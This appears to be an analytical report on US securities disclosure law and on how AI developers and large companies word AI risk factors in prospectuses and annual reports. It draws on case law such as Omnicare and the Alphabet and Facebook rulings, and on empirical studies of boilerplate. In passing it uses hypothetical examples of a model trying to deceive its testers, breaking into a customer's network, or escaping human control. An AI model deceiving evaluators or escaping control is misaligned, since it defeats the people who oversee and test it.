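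A company can be liable for omitting a material risk from its prospectus, even if every sentence in the document is accurate. Item 105 requires a prospectus to discuss material risks, and Section 11 covers the omission of facts "required to be stated therein", wording that the Supreme Court contrasted with that of Rule 10b-5. The Court also pointed out that the SEC can enforce its own rules against silence in later reports. After the first sale, then, the duty to disclose a risk that the company has never mentioned depends mostly on whether the SEC chooses to enforce it.

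Shareholders can sometimes sue over half-truths that a company told the public outside its formal filings. In the Facebook case, the Ninth Circuit let them sue over the company's assurances that users controlled their own data, but dismissed claims over statements that only repeated its commitment to "transparency and control". An AI developer takes little legal risk by saying that it is committed to safety. Saying that it releases only models that have passed a particular test is riskier but more useful.

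### Opinions about safety

Much of what a developer says about danger is opinion, such as "we believe our safeguards are adequate." The leading case on opinions, *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council*, arose from a registration statement in which Omnicare said it believed it was obeying federal and state law. Pension funds that had bought the shares called those statements untrue and misleading, according to Berman Tabacco's *Supreme Court Holds That Statements of Opinion May Support Claims of Liability* (2015).

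The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension* (2015) explains that an opinion can still create liability if the company did not believe it, or if the company omitted facts about its inquiry or knowledge that conflict with what a reasonable investor would take the opinion to mean. A company that says "we believe our conduct is lawful" without having asked a lawyer could mislead buyers, who would assume it had some such basis. But the company does not have to report every doubt, such as, in the Court's example, that of one junior lawyer who questions a practice that six senior colleagues have approved.

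How the ruling applies to AI depends heavily on who disagrees. A developer can probably call its safeguards adequate despite the objections of one new researcher. It would face a greater risk of liability if the head of its safety team had written that the safeguards would fail, or if nobody had tested them. The hardest cases lie between these, such as when experts at the same company disagree by a factor of ten about the chance of a catastrophe. No court has said how much of such a disagreement investors are entitled to hear about. The developer can avoid the problem by publishing no opinion, which under *Macquarie* is usually safe outside the prospectus.

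### Risks that have already happened

Risk factors usually say that something "could" or "may" happen, which can mislead readers if it has already happened. Alphabet, Google's parent, warned in its annual report for 2017 that concerns about privacy "could" damage its reputation and results. In 2018 its staff discovered a flaw in the Google+ social network that had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users to outside software developers. Staff predicted in an internal memorandum that regulators would respond immediately if the public found out. Alphabet repeated the warning in its next two quarterly reports and said that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit held that shareholders had a plausible claim, because Alphabet had warned that something could happen when the company knew it already had.

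The court extended the rule in the Facebook case. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic, used a personality quiz on Facebook, taken by about 250,000 people, to collect data on more than 30 million. He shared the data with Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. In December 2015, a Facebook executive told the firm that it had broken Facebook's rules, and the firm's chief executive later refused to certify that it had deleted all the data. In February 2017, Facebook's annual report warned that improper access to user data "could" harm its business. When newspapers published the story in March 2018, Facebook's shares fell by almost 18 percent in a week, a loss of more than $100 billion.

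Facebook argued that its business had not yet suffered when it filed the report, so the harm it had warned of was still hypothetical. Judge Patrick Bumatay, dissenting on this point, would have required the shareholders to show that Facebook knew the breach would lead to immediate harm. The majority held that describing misuse of users' data as a possibility when it had already occurred could mislead investors, even if nobody yet knew what the misuse would cost. The ruling let the claim go forward but did not find that Facebook had committed fraud.

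The Department of Justice defends this approach with the example of an estate agent who, just after a wave of burglaries in the neighborhood, tells a buyer that "a rise in crime could reduce the value of the property". The statement misleads the buyer even if prices have not begun to fall. But what a warning implies depends on its context. A warning that rain would cancel next month's concert, for example, implies nothing about whether it rained yesterday.

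Facebook also argued that its annual report could not have misled anyone because the press had already reported the story. Investors do lose such cases if the market already knew the truth, but the Ninth Circuit rejected the argument because Facebook had answered the early articles by saying only that it was "carefully investigating". As with the "total mix" test, an AI developer could make this argument about the general danger of catastrophe, but not about a particular test or incident that it had never confirmed.

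The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal and held argument in November 2024. It then dismissed the case in *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024), with a single sentence saying only that it should not have taken the case. The Ninth Circuit's decision therefore stands, as BCLP's *U.S. Supreme Court Changes Its Mind, Will Not Decide Facebook Dispute* (2024) notes, and it binds federal trial courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

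Courts elsewhere have been more lenient. In 2015 the Sixth Circuit rejected a claim against the restaurant company Yum! Brands, which had warned of possible food safety problems after eight batches of chicken in China had tested positive for drug residues. The court called such warnings "inherently prospective" and suggested that the batches mattered little to so large a business. In May 2026 the Second Circuit dismissed a suit against the clothing retailer Gap, which had warned that it might misjudge demand when it allegedly already had. The court explained, in a passage quoted by Cornerstone Research, that these were "ubiquitous risks in the industry". No reasonable investor would think that a clothing company had never ordered too much stock. The court contrasted such risks with discrete events.

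This distinction would matter a great deal for AI. Every developer's models sometimes state falsehoods, so a warning that they "may" do so misleads hardly anyone. A warning that a model "could" break into computer systems could mislead investors if one of the company's models has just broken into a customer's network. Laboratory tests are harder to classify. If a model tries to deceive its testers in an artificial exercise, the company can say that the risk of deception in real use remains hypothetical. Investors can answer that they would still want to know about the attempt. The wording of the risk factor might decide the matter. After such a test, "our models may attempt to deceive people" would be misleading, while "deception by our models may harm customers" would be easier to defend.

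Business groups object that the Ninth Circuit's rule will overwhelm investors with old incidents. WLF's *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024), a note by an advocacy group that filed a brief on Facebook's side, says that companies will have to "overdisclose" immaterial events. The Department of Justice replies that trivial or remote events do not make a warning misleading, and that Facebook itself admitted the feared surge in liability had not occurred, although courts had allowed similar claims for years. The reply is convincing on liability, but a cautious lawyer may add the old incidents anyway. An easy way to do so is to write that such events "have occurred and may occur again". Facebook had said this about hacking and viruses, but it did not protect the company because it did not cover what Cambridge Analytica had done.

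### Protection for forecasts

Congress created a safe harbor in the 1995 Act so that companies could publish forecasts, which investors value, without facing a lawsuit each time one proved wrong. In a private suit, a company is not liable for a forward-looking statement that comes with "meaningful cautionary statements" naming important factors that could make the results differ. The company is also protected if investors cannot prove that it actually knew the forecast was false. Several appeals courts treat these as separate protections, so adequate warnings can protect a company even if it did not believe its own forecast.

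The safe harbor protects predictions but does not excuse a false impression of the present. Twitter announced that it would improve an advertising product gradually, "over multiple quarters", and that the work was unfinished, but it did not disclose the effect of a software bug it knew about. The Ninth Circuit held that the safe harbor covered the announcement. Facebook's warnings about user data did not qualify because they were broad and did not acknowledge what had already gone wrong.

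Congress excluded initial public offerings from the statutory safe harbor for forward-looking statements. A company selling shares to the public for the first time has no record of published forecasts for buyers to check, and it has a reason to exaggerate. If a developer predicts in its first prospectus that its models will do most office work within three years, the safe harbor does not apply, though it could cover the same prediction in a quarterly report a year later.

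Warnings still offer legal protection despite the exclusion, because judges had developed a similar protection before 1995. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, a forecast is not misleading if specific accompanying warnings make the danger plain. In 1993, the Third Circuit dismissed a suit by people who had bought $675 million of bonds to finance the Trump Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. The prospectus stated the borrower's belief that the casino would earn enough to repay the debt, but it also explained in detail why it might not. Courts still apply the doctrine to first offerings.

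In principle both protections favor candor, since they require specific warnings. But a company cannot know in advance which of its risks a court will later call important. Lawyers include every risk they can think of, because leaving one out may lead to a lawsuit and adding it takes only a paragraph. Atkins asks whether risk factors are now mainly a tool for building these defenses, and calls them "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". They are a less reliable defense than their length suggests. In *Nobody Can Read the Prospectus*, the financial columnist Matt Levine (2026) describes the company that answers a lawsuit by pointing to a warning on page 73 of its annual report, and adds that this "doesn't work that often".

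### Who can sue

To settle an antitrust case, the trading-stamp company Blue Chip Stamps had to offer some of its shares at a low price to retailers that its practices had allegedly harmed. Manor Drug Stores, one of those retailers, did not buy. It later sued under Rule 10b-5, claiming that the company had deliberately made the prospectus too gloomy so that the retailers would refuse the shares and it could sell them to the public for more. In *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), the Supreme Court held that only people who bought or sold securities can bring a private claim under the rule. It feared that otherwise anyone could falsely claim that they would have bought shares.

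The case is best known for limiting who can sue, but its facts are just as relevant here, because the complaint was about excessive warning. Under this rule, people who decide not to buy because a prospectus is too gloomy cannot sue. Those who buy anyway have probably paid too little and lost nothing. Someone who already owned shares and sold them cheaply could have a claim, but there are few such people in a first offering. A company that exaggerates its risks therefore has little to fear from investor lawsuits, and is restrained instead by its wish to sell its shares at a good price.

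People harmed by a product have no claim under either law unless they also traded the company's shares. Those whose data Cambridge Analytica took could not have sued as deceived investors, though other laws might have helped them. Government agencies can bring cases without having bought shares, and two of them penalized Facebook over its handling of user data. The SEC, which accused the company of misleading investors with hypothetical risk factors, settled for $100 million. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, imposed a penalty fifty times as large for deceiving users about their privacy ($5 billion, as the Department of Justice reports).

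Even investors may find it harder to reach a court. Since the SEC dropped its opposition to mandatory arbitration in 2025, whether a company can require shareholders to arbitrate in private depends largely on where it is incorporated. Delaware has banned the practice for federal securities claims. In February 2026, SEC Chairman Paul Atkins asked an audience in Dallas what Texas would do. Arbitration would also leave the public less informed, since documents that emerge in open court are one way outsiders learn what a company knew.

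### Lawsuits over AI

Investors filed 15 AI-related securities class actions in federal court in the first half of 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025 and 7 in 2023, according to Cornerstone Research. Seven of the 15 were about developing AI products, and most of the others were about data centers or hardware. All 15 included claims under Rule 10b-5 and its parent statute. Only one also included a Section 11 claim, which is unsurprising because most leading developers had not yet sold shares to the public.

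These cases made up only 13 percent of the main category of securities suits, but they accounted for 73 percent of the market value that companies in that category lost at the end of the periods in dispute, or about $385 billion. That figure includes losses unrelated to the alleged deception and does not indicate what courts will award. Trials are rare, and the three securities class actions that reached a jury verdict in the first half of 2026 were the first to do so since 2024. In one of them, the jury found Elon Musk liable for false or misleading statements about the number of fake accounts on Twitter.

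The SEC has pursued companies that overstate what their AI can do, a practice known as AI washing. In January 2025 it settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold restaurants a system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had said the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, but the SEC found that the vast majority of orders had required human help. Presto had also failed for a time to disclose that another company owned and operated the technology. The SEC imposed no fine, citing Presto's cooperation and poor finances.

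It is fairly simple to check whether a claim that a product works misleads buyers, since somebody can count the orders. A suit over concealed danger would be harder, because investors would have to show what the developer's staff had found, why it was material, and that disclosing it, rather than general worry about AI, had lowered the share price. *Alphabet* and *Facebook* suggest that such a suit could succeed if there were a dated incident and a record of who knew about it.

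### What a careful lawyer would advise

Lawyers advise companies to warn about widely known dangers. A statement that advanced AI might cause catastrophic harm helps a company defend itself if such harm occurs, and almost nobody can sue because the statement was too alarming. Outside securities law, however, an injured person could use the warning as evidence that the company knew of the danger, which gives the company a reason to keep the warning general.

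The incentives for candor are strongest after an incident has occurred. A developer that knows of a serious incident but warns only that one "could" happen runs a real risk of liability, at least in the Ninth Circuit. It can remove that risk by describing the incident or, outside the prospectus, by dropping the warning. Readers are likely to notice if a warning from the previous year disappears, so the developer is more likely to describe the incident.

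Internal judgments are the information companies are most likely to keep private. Investors and the public would want to know about an estimate that a model has a 5 percent chance of escaping human control, but publishing it gives plaintiffs a precise statement to attack and lets them request the drafts and dissents behind it. If the estimate is material, a company still has reason under Section 11 to disclose its substance in the prospectus. In a later annual report, the company can usually omit it without risking a private suit, as long as nothing else in the report suggests a more optimistic view.

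Companies therefore have the strongest legal reason to describe their risks fully in their first prospectus. That reason returns if a company registers more shares or bonds for sale to the public, because those offerings usually incorporate its latest annual report, which makes the report subject to Section 11. AI developers need a great deal of capital and may return to the market often. But a developer that could fund its next models from its own revenue would face less legal pressure to disclose risks just as those models became more capable.

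## What public companies say about AI in their annual reports

In 2025, 83 percent of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, disclosed AI as a risk, up from 12 percent in 2023, according to the Conference Board, a business research group (*In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, PR Newswire, 2026). The warnings are mostly short, and they treat danger to other people chiefly as a risk to the company.

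### How many companies warn about AI

The share depends on which companies the researchers count and what they count as a warning. The Conference Board (2025) had earlier put the 2025 figure at 72 percent, using annual reports available by August 15, 2025. The difference between 72 and 83 percent is about 55 companies. Some of them may have filed later, since a company whose financial year ends in September does not report until the autumn. According to CFO Brew's *72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI risks on 10-Ks* (2025), the Board's definition of AI includes robotics, automation and machine learning as well as language models, so a manufacturer that warns about its robots could count.

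Smaller companies mention AI less. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". For the financial year 2024, 43 percent of companies used such terms in their risk factors, up from 4 percent for 2020. The researchers checked 385 randomly chosen matches by hand, and all but two referred to AI. They did not estimate how many relevant passages the search missed, so the true share may be slightly higher.

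| Count | Companies | Annual reports | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference Board, in PR Newswire | S&P 500 | 2025 | Discloses AI as a risk | 83% |
| The Conference Board | S&P 500 | Available by August 15, 2025 | Reports AI, broadly defined, as a material risk | 72% |
| Arize AI, in Strauss and colleagues | Fortune 500 | 2024 | Cites AI as a risk factor | 56% |
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | About 7,000 companies of all sizes | Financial year 2024 | Uses an AI term in the risk factors | 43% |

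Most of the growth came from companies raising the subject for the first time. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that between 2022 and 2024, the share of companies that mentioned AI risk rose about sevenfold and the number of mentions rose more than tenfold. The average number of mentions per company that raised the subject therefore grew by only about half. In 2024, companies averaged 2.7 sentences on AI risk, or roughly six per company that raised the subject if the average includes those that didn't.

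In the same year, 26 percent of companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business, while 7 percent did the reverse. Some of the 26 percent may use little AI but fear what hackers or competitors will do with it. Others may have added a warning because other companies were adding one. When five in six of the largest companies warn about AI, a warning does not help a reader tell a company that trains frontier models from one that has bought a customer service chatbot.

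Warnings about AI have also spread much faster than AI expertise on boards. Only 2.7 percent of S&P 500 directors had disclosed experience in AI in 2025, up from 1.5 percent in 2021, although 51 percent had disclosed experience in technology generally. Warnings have risen similarly in Europe. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) describes a sharp increase after 2023 among S&P Europe 350 companies, led by financial, industrial, communications and technology firms.

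### What the warnings cover

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read the AI passages in 50 of the reports for 2024 to find out what companies were warning about. They chose the ten largest listed US technology companies, including Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, and 20 companies at random. The other 20 had just mentioned AI risk for the first time and did not mention AI in the description of their business. After removing headings and vague remarks such as "we use AI", the researchers had 444 sentences left.

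Two of the researchers independently labeled each sentence as legal, competitive, reputational or societal, or as several of these. They agreed at least 90 percent of the time on every category except competitive risk, where they agreed 82 percent. They settled their disagreements by discussion, and used a taxonomy of AI risks from MIT to sort the societal sentences into narrower groups.

Legal risk received the most attention, with an average of 11 sentences per report. Companies worried about uncertain regulation, the cost of compliance, lawsuits and intellectual property. Competitive risk averaged eight sentences, mostly about falling behind or having to invest heavily to keep up. Societal risk averaged five and reputational risk two. The ranking is more reliable than the averages. The 20 newcomers contributed only about five sentences each, yet the paper reports that they averaged nine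 on legal risk alone, so the researchers must have counted in some other way.

The societal warnings mostly concerned crime by outsiders, such as cyberattacks and fraud, and breaches of privacy through the company's own use of AI. About 30 percent of the technology companies, and a similar share of the random group, mentioned discrimination or toxic content. The researchers found no sentence on AI's environmental damage or on workers losing their livelihoods. They also found none on dangerous capabilities, a category in the taxonomy that includes skill at deception and weapons development. That absence is hard to attribute to chance in sampling, because the sample included ten of the world's most important technology companies, but a keyword search could have missed a passage that never used an AI term.

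The study did not measure how generic the text was. The researchers describe boilerplate as common in all three groups and noticed that the large technology companies tended to blame harm on faulty data or on other people's misuse. Some of the more concrete admissions came from companies that only use AI. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment fund, warned that neither it nor the companies it owns can "fully validate" how AI turns inputs into outputs or the accuracy of that process. Cognizant, which provides technology services, said that testing new AI applications for security, accuracy and bias could reduce its profit margins. Though relatively specific, this warning covers only the cost of the tests and not their results.

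### How harm to society becomes harm to the company

Microsoft and Alphabet, which both build advanced AI, have filed annual reports since the study. Microsoft's covers the year to June 2026, and Alphabet's covers 2025. Both companies acknowledge that AI may hurt people outside the company, then explain how that would harm the business.

| Company | Harm to other people | Consequence for the company |
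|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AI incidents could "cause harm to individuals, customers, or society" | Liability, litigation and "brand, reputational, or competitive harm" |
| Microsoft | Emotionally engaging AI may pose "distinct risks for children and adolescents" | Fines and "civil or criminal liability" for breaking child-safety rules |
| Microsoft | AI raises energy use and emissions | Missed sustainability goals, which could lead to lawsuits |
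| Alphabet | AI may harm "human rights, privacy, employment, or other social concerns" | "claims, lawsuits, brand or reputational harm, and increased regulatory scrutiny" |

The headings follow the same pattern. In its heading, Alphabet warns that problems with AI may lead to "reputational harm and increased liability exposure". In the text below, it concedes that some uses of AI "may have broad effects on society", but it does not describe those effects, say how likely they are or estimate how many people they might reach. Item 105 does not require this information, because the rule covers only how a risk affects the company.

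Microsoft's risk factors include four paragraphs on whether its investment in cloud computing and AI will pay off and one on harm from AI. The four paragraphs cover interest rates, component prices, customers who move to rivals and partners who also compete with the company. Alphabet tells investors that it is "developing frontier generative AI models" under the heading of competition, where it also discusses the cost of equipment and the chance that another company will build something better.

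Microsoft is more candid about past problems than the large technology companies in the 2024 study generally were. It says that its systems' training methods "may be flawed", and that bad practices "by Microsoft or others" could cause incidents. It also says that it has "experienced, and expect[s] to continue to experience" AI products having unintended consequences or operating in ways inconsistent with its own policies. The Ninth Circuit's decisions against Alphabet and Facebook give companies good reason not to describe events that have already happened as merely possible. But Microsoft does not name a product, give a date or describe the harm.

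Microsoft's report describes AI incidents only in general terms, but its risk factors on cybersecurity are much more specific. They describe an attack that began in late November 2023, in which hackers working for a foreign state guessed the password of an old test account, got into company email and reached some source code. Microsoft had already announced the attack in a current report in January 2024, so it lost little by describing it again. One company's report is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the idea that requiring companies to announce particular events makes their later risk factors more informative.

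Microsoft also opens its risk factors with a disclaimer that any past events it mentions are only examples, not "a complete listing" or a statement about whether other such events have occurred. The disclaimer seems designed to defeat lawsuits like the one against Facebook, but a court might still find that a particular warning misled investors.

In February 2026, Ervine searched filings for language like Alphabet's text on society and quoted nearly the same three sentences, without naming the company that wrote them. In her version, the company may fail to resolve all "issues, deficiencies, and/or failures" before they arise, while Alphabet's report has "and" instead of "and/or". It seems that either Alphabet's lawyers changed the conjunction after an earlier report, or another company was using their text.

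Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues quote Meta's report for 2024 as an example of the vague style. Meta warned of "significant risks involved in developing and deploying AI", but the rest of the sentence is about whether AI would improve its products or profits. Meta added that it might not have "insight into, or control over" what third parties do with such technology. That admission mattered more for Meta than for most companies, because Meta had let anyone download several of its most capable models and could not take them back. An explanation of that difference would have helped investors, but almost any company that licenses software could have written the same sentence. The same is true of Meta's reminder, elsewhere in the report, that its management cannot "predict all risks".

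### Loss of control, biological weapons and extinction

In their risk factors on AI, misuse, security and regulation, Microsoft and Alphabet do not mention losing control of an AI system, the use of AI to make biological weapons, or human extinction. The best evidence on Meta is the 50-company study, which included Meta's 2024 report and found nothing on dangerous capabilities.

Microsoft comes closest to discussing loss of control when it says that "agentic" systems, which take actions on their own, may need human review. It does not say what could happen if the review failed. On misuse, it warns that customers or "malicious actors" may use its AI for fraudulent, abusive or unlawful purposes, and that this could lead to "reputational harm, regulatory scrutiny, service disruptions" and other damage to its business. This warning is broad enough to cover both a fake product review and a biological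 attack.

Microsoft's report uses the word "catastrophic" in a risk factor about earthquakes, extreme weather, cyberattacks, terrorism and pandemics, which could interrupt the company's sales or disable its data centers. Microsoft does not discuss whether AI could cause any of these events, though it says elsewhere that attackers use AI to find and exploit weaknesses in software.

Microsoft and Alphabet address catastrophic risk indirectly in their reports, by discussing laws that governments have passed or might pass to control it. Microsoft lists "frontier model safety" as a subject of new regulation and warns that governments may restrict advanced models for safety or national security reasons. Alphabet names the laws that California and New York passed in 2025, each of which "imposes safety and reporting obligations on developers of frontier models". Legislators wrote those laws because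 they feared mass casualties and enormous damage. Alphabet tells investors that the laws could bring penalties and compliance costs, but doesn't mention those dangers.

The companies discuss that danger in other documents. Microsoft, Google and Meta have each published a safety framework that calls for testing, before a model is released, whether it could help with biological or chemical weapons. But Microsoft and Alphabet both state that the information on their websites is not part of their annual reports. Investors could still sue under Rule 10b-5 over a material falsehood in a framework, but if the company later sold more shares or bonds to the public, Section 11 would cover its annual report and not the framework. So the document in which Google discusses what its models might do to the world exposes it to less legal liability than its annual report does.

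None of this shows that the companies have broken the law. Alphabet earned more than 70 percent of its 2025 revenue from advertising, so a danger that would dominate the prospects of a company that sells only AI may look smaller beside Alphabet's advertising business. Its lawyers could also argue that investors already know about the risk of extinction from the news. These arguments are weaker for a disaster that people would survive, because a diversified company has more to lose from it. For example, an accident at Google DeepMind could also turn users and governments against Google's search engine. Anthropic's prospectus has since shown that a securities filing can include the threat of extinction.

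### What companies announce between annual reports

Companies also seem to say little about AI's dangers in current reports, where they could disclose them more promptly than in annual reports. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related current reports that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. They used GPT-5 nano, a small language model, to classify the tone of those with enough text. It labeled about two-thirds positive (4,952), 1,367 negative and 1,121 neutral. The reports mostly announce business, such as licensing deals, purchases of computing power, partnerships and financial results. The researchers write that safety and guardrails "rarely feature", but they give no figure.

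The model's tone labels are weaker evidence than the subject matter. The researchers do not report checking them against human judgment, and a cheerful announcement can contain a serious warning. A negative label need not mean danger either, since a company could get one for missing its sales forecast. The filings mostly cover agreements and results, which is unsurprising because the form is meant for announcing them.

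Companies in the dataset have not used current reports to fill the gap left by annual ones. Strauss and colleagues found that many AI announcements came under Item 8.01, a voluntary category for events that fit nowhere else, and they think companies are unsure where such news belongs. A developer could use the same category today to announce a dangerous test result, without the SEC having to change anything.

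Five of the largest technology companies together filed less than 1 percent of the reports. In almost three years, Amazon filed 14, Meta 12, Nvidia 11, Microsoft 10 and Alphabet 9. Their size is probably part of the reason, because a contract or an accident that would be material to a small software company may not be material to Microsoft.

### What SEC staff ask companies to change

SEC staff review companies' filings and send comment letters that ask for explanations or revisions. The company replies, often promising to change its next report, and the SEC publishes the exchange after the review ends. In *SEC Comment Letter Trend*, Orrick lawyers Mogilevich, Ho and Bee examine a sample of these letters and count at least 92 separate comments on AI since 2021. Strauss and colleagues, citing this analysis, write that the staff consistently asked for more specifics.

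According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the SEC said in a 2024 statement on its review program that companies should explain what they mean by AI, disclose the risks particular to their own business, and have evidence for what they claim. If SEC staff strictly applied the request for business-specific risks to Alphabet's paragraph on society, Alphabet would have to say which of its products might affect employment or human rights, and how.

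The reviews continued after the SEC's leadership changed in 2025. Donohue, a partner at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, says staff that year used targeted comments to question how companies described AI. Their main worry was still AI washing. When staff ask a company to prove that its product uses AI, they protect investors from hype but do not bring out evidence that the product is dangerous. Staff also send letters to only some of the companies that might need them. Orrick's 92 comments came from a sample, so the full number is higher, but about 3,000 companies mentioned AI among their risks for 2024 alone.

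On December 4, 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which represents investors but cannot make rules, voted to recommend firmer guidance on AI disclosure. The committee complained of a "lack of consistency" that makes companies hard to compare, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It wanted each company to define AI, describe how its board oversees the technology, and report on important uses of it, both internally and in consumer products. By May 2026 the SEC had still adopted no disclosure rules specific to AI, as Mayer Brown's *Market Trends 2025/26* (2026) notes, so its staff were relying on the general rules on materiality and fraud. Investors would learn more about where companies use AI from the disclosures the committee wanted, but a developer could make all of them without revealing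 what its safety researchers had found in an unreleased model.

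## Why risk factors become boilerplate

Eagle Materials, which makes building products, warned in its annual report for 2009 that economic and market conditions could affect the value of its pension assets. An SEC reviewer called the warning "too broad and generic" and asked why the risk was particular to Eagle (Hope, Hu and Lu 2016, *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*). Almost any company with a pension fund could have used the same sentence. The SEC has told companies to avoid such boilerplate for as long as annual reports have had a risk section. Companies keep writing it because it takes little effort and is fairly safe, while giving more detail can hurt them.

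### Cheap protection

Adding a warning takes only a paragraph, so it can be worthwhile even if it rarely protects the company in court. Huang, Shen and Zang (2018) argue in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005* that the SEC created some of this protection by accident. The SEC required companies to disclose risk factors to inform investors, but the same text may also count as the "meaningful" warning that shields a company's forecasts.

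Judges seem to favor long and vague warnings. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate* (2018) examined 144 lawsuits in which a judge had ruled on whether a company's warnings were good enough to protect its forecasts. It compared each company's risk section with that of its closest peer on length and on vagueness, measured by how rarely the section named a person, place, organization, date or amount. Judges were 7.6 percent less likely to reject a section at the 75th percentile for length than one at the 25th, and 13.7 percent less likely for the same difference in vagueness.

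The judges' opinions suggest why. Judges most often rejected a set of warnings because the company had left out a material risk, and a vague warning leaves out less because it covers more possible disasters. Some judges also took length as a sign of effort. One, dismissing a suit against Motorola, noted that the company's risk factors extended "beyond eight pages". But all the companies studied had been sued, and the vaguer sections may have been better in ways the researchers did not measure. The study also covers only forecasts. A vague warning gives much less protection when the event has already happened, as the cases against Alphabet and Facebook show.

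Earlier research cited in the same paper links longer risk sections to more volatile shares and a higher cost of capital. Companies still have a reason to add paragraphs, because their lawyers can easily imagine a lawsuit over an omission, while nobody at the company can observe how one more paragraph affects its cost of capital.

### Copying what has already passed

A lawyer who reuses another company's warning knows that it has passed scrutiny at least once. One federal judge approved the warnings of Fusion-io, a data-storage company, because they were "virtually identical to language approved by the Ninth Circuit". Large audit firms also give clients templates based on other companies' reports. A director at one of the four largest told researchers that his firm keeps a database of risk factors and the SEC's comments on them, which it uses to estimate how likely the SEC is to send a letter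 about a client's text.

The SEC's reviews may reward copying as well. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate* also examined 33,725 annual reports, of which just under 5 percent had drawn an SEC letter about risk factors. Reports that relied on phrases common in their own industry drew fewer letters, though the effect was small, about 0.5 percent between the 25th and 75th percentiles of reliance on such phrases. Phrases common across all industries had no such effect. The SEC assigns reviewers by industry, so phrases common in an industry may look normal to its reviewers.

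Only a few frontier developers exist, and none had a stand-alone prospectus to copy before 2026, so the first to file are likely to supply the wording for the rest. Later companies will have a harder time defending vague warnings to the SEC's staff if the first filers' warnings are specific, and an easier time if they are vague.

### What detail gives away

Some companies stay vague to keep information from competitors. Hope and colleagues used spending on research and development as a rough gauge of how much a company has to protect. In 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011, companies that spent more on research, relative to their size, wrote less specific risk factors. Frontier developers spend heavily on research, so if they follow this pattern, their warnings will be vague. But secrecy is a better excuse for omitting how a model was trained, which could help a competitor build one,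 than for omitting that the model failed a safety test, which would help a competitor much less.

Detail can also help plaintiffs and regulators. In 2023 the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds over its public statements about cybersecurity, including its risk factors, and cited internal documents that allegedly contradicted them. A court dismissed most of the charges in July 2024. *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier* (Kingsley, Solomon and Jaconi, 2024) says the case should prompt companies to match their public warnings to what they tell their own managers. However, a company worried about liability could also achieve this consistency by putting less in writing internally.

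Vague risk factors also carry some legal risk. In 2015 investors sued the furniture seller Wayfair, complaining that its risk factor on competition did not name its rival Overstock. But a company that names one competitor has to consider naming the others, and it can avoid that decision by writing only that it faces "intense competition."

### Why old warnings stay

Leaving a warning in place is easier than deleting it, because whoever deletes it has to decide that the danger has passed and will look foolish if the harm then occurs. The SEC seldom asks companies to remove warnings. In a random sample of 200 letters about risk factors, its staff asked companies to add a risk 57 times and to remove one only 7 times.

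Companies do eventually delete some warnings. COVID-19 was still among the most common entries under the heading "General Risk Factors" in reports that large companies filed up to April 2024, almost a year after the World Health Organization declared the emergency over. By the following year it was no longer among them.

Vague text also lasts longer because events rarely make it out of date. *Limited Risk Disclosure Updates Despite Political and Economic Volatility* (Kingsley and Jaconi, 2026) examines the first quarterly reports that 427 large companies filed after April 2, 2025, when new US tariffs were disrupting trade. Of these companies, 333 reported no changes to their risk factors. Of the 94 that did, 81 mentioned trade policy. Some of the 333 may have been barely affected. Others had probably already written that trade policy "may change" and could argue that this wording covered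 the tariffs. An AI developer that has warned of "unexpected model behavior" could make the same argument after almost any incident.

### No duty to rank

Item 105 doesn't require companies to estimate the probability of their risks or rank them, so a remote risk can take up as much space as a likely one. In Cooley's *Drafting Risk Factors in a New AI Era*, the securities lawyer Broc Romanek warns against a "kitchen sink" list that buries the real risks among highly unlikely ones. He advises companies to list the most serious risks first and to reorder the list as circumstances change.

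Many companies already seem to do something like this. *Voluntary Disclosure Through the Prominence of Risk Factors in the 10-K* (Chin, Liu and Moffitt, 2026) examines where companies placed their warnings about credit and about goodwill, the amount a buyer pays for a business beyond the value of its identifiable assets. Companies that placed these warnings nearer the top were more likely to suffer credit downgrades, bankruptcies and write-downs of goodwill. A warning's position helped predict these outcomes even after the researchers accounted for the text and other common measures of risk. The researchers suggest that fear of lawsuits constrains the order of warnings less than it constrains their wording.

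A reader of an AI developer's filing could therefore learn something from whether catastrophic risk is listed second or fortieth. But AI catastrophes, unlike credit downgrades, don't happen often enough for researchers to test such a signal. A developer might also list catastrophe first to impress readers with its candor.

### Whether the text still informs

Companies' risk factors are related to their actual risks, so they are not entirely boilerplate. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2014) found that riskier companies disclose more risk factors and give more space to the kinds of risk they face. Companies with heavy debts, for instance, write more about debt. Companies that used more words from a prepared list of risk terms later had more volatile shares, even after the researchers allowed for past volatility.

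Kravet and Muslu (2013) counted the sentences in each annual report that contained words expressing uncertainty, and compared the total with the previous year's. When the number rose, trading volume also rose in the three days around the filing, and the share price was more volatile afterwards. This could mean that the warnings contained news, or only that more warnings made investors nervous.

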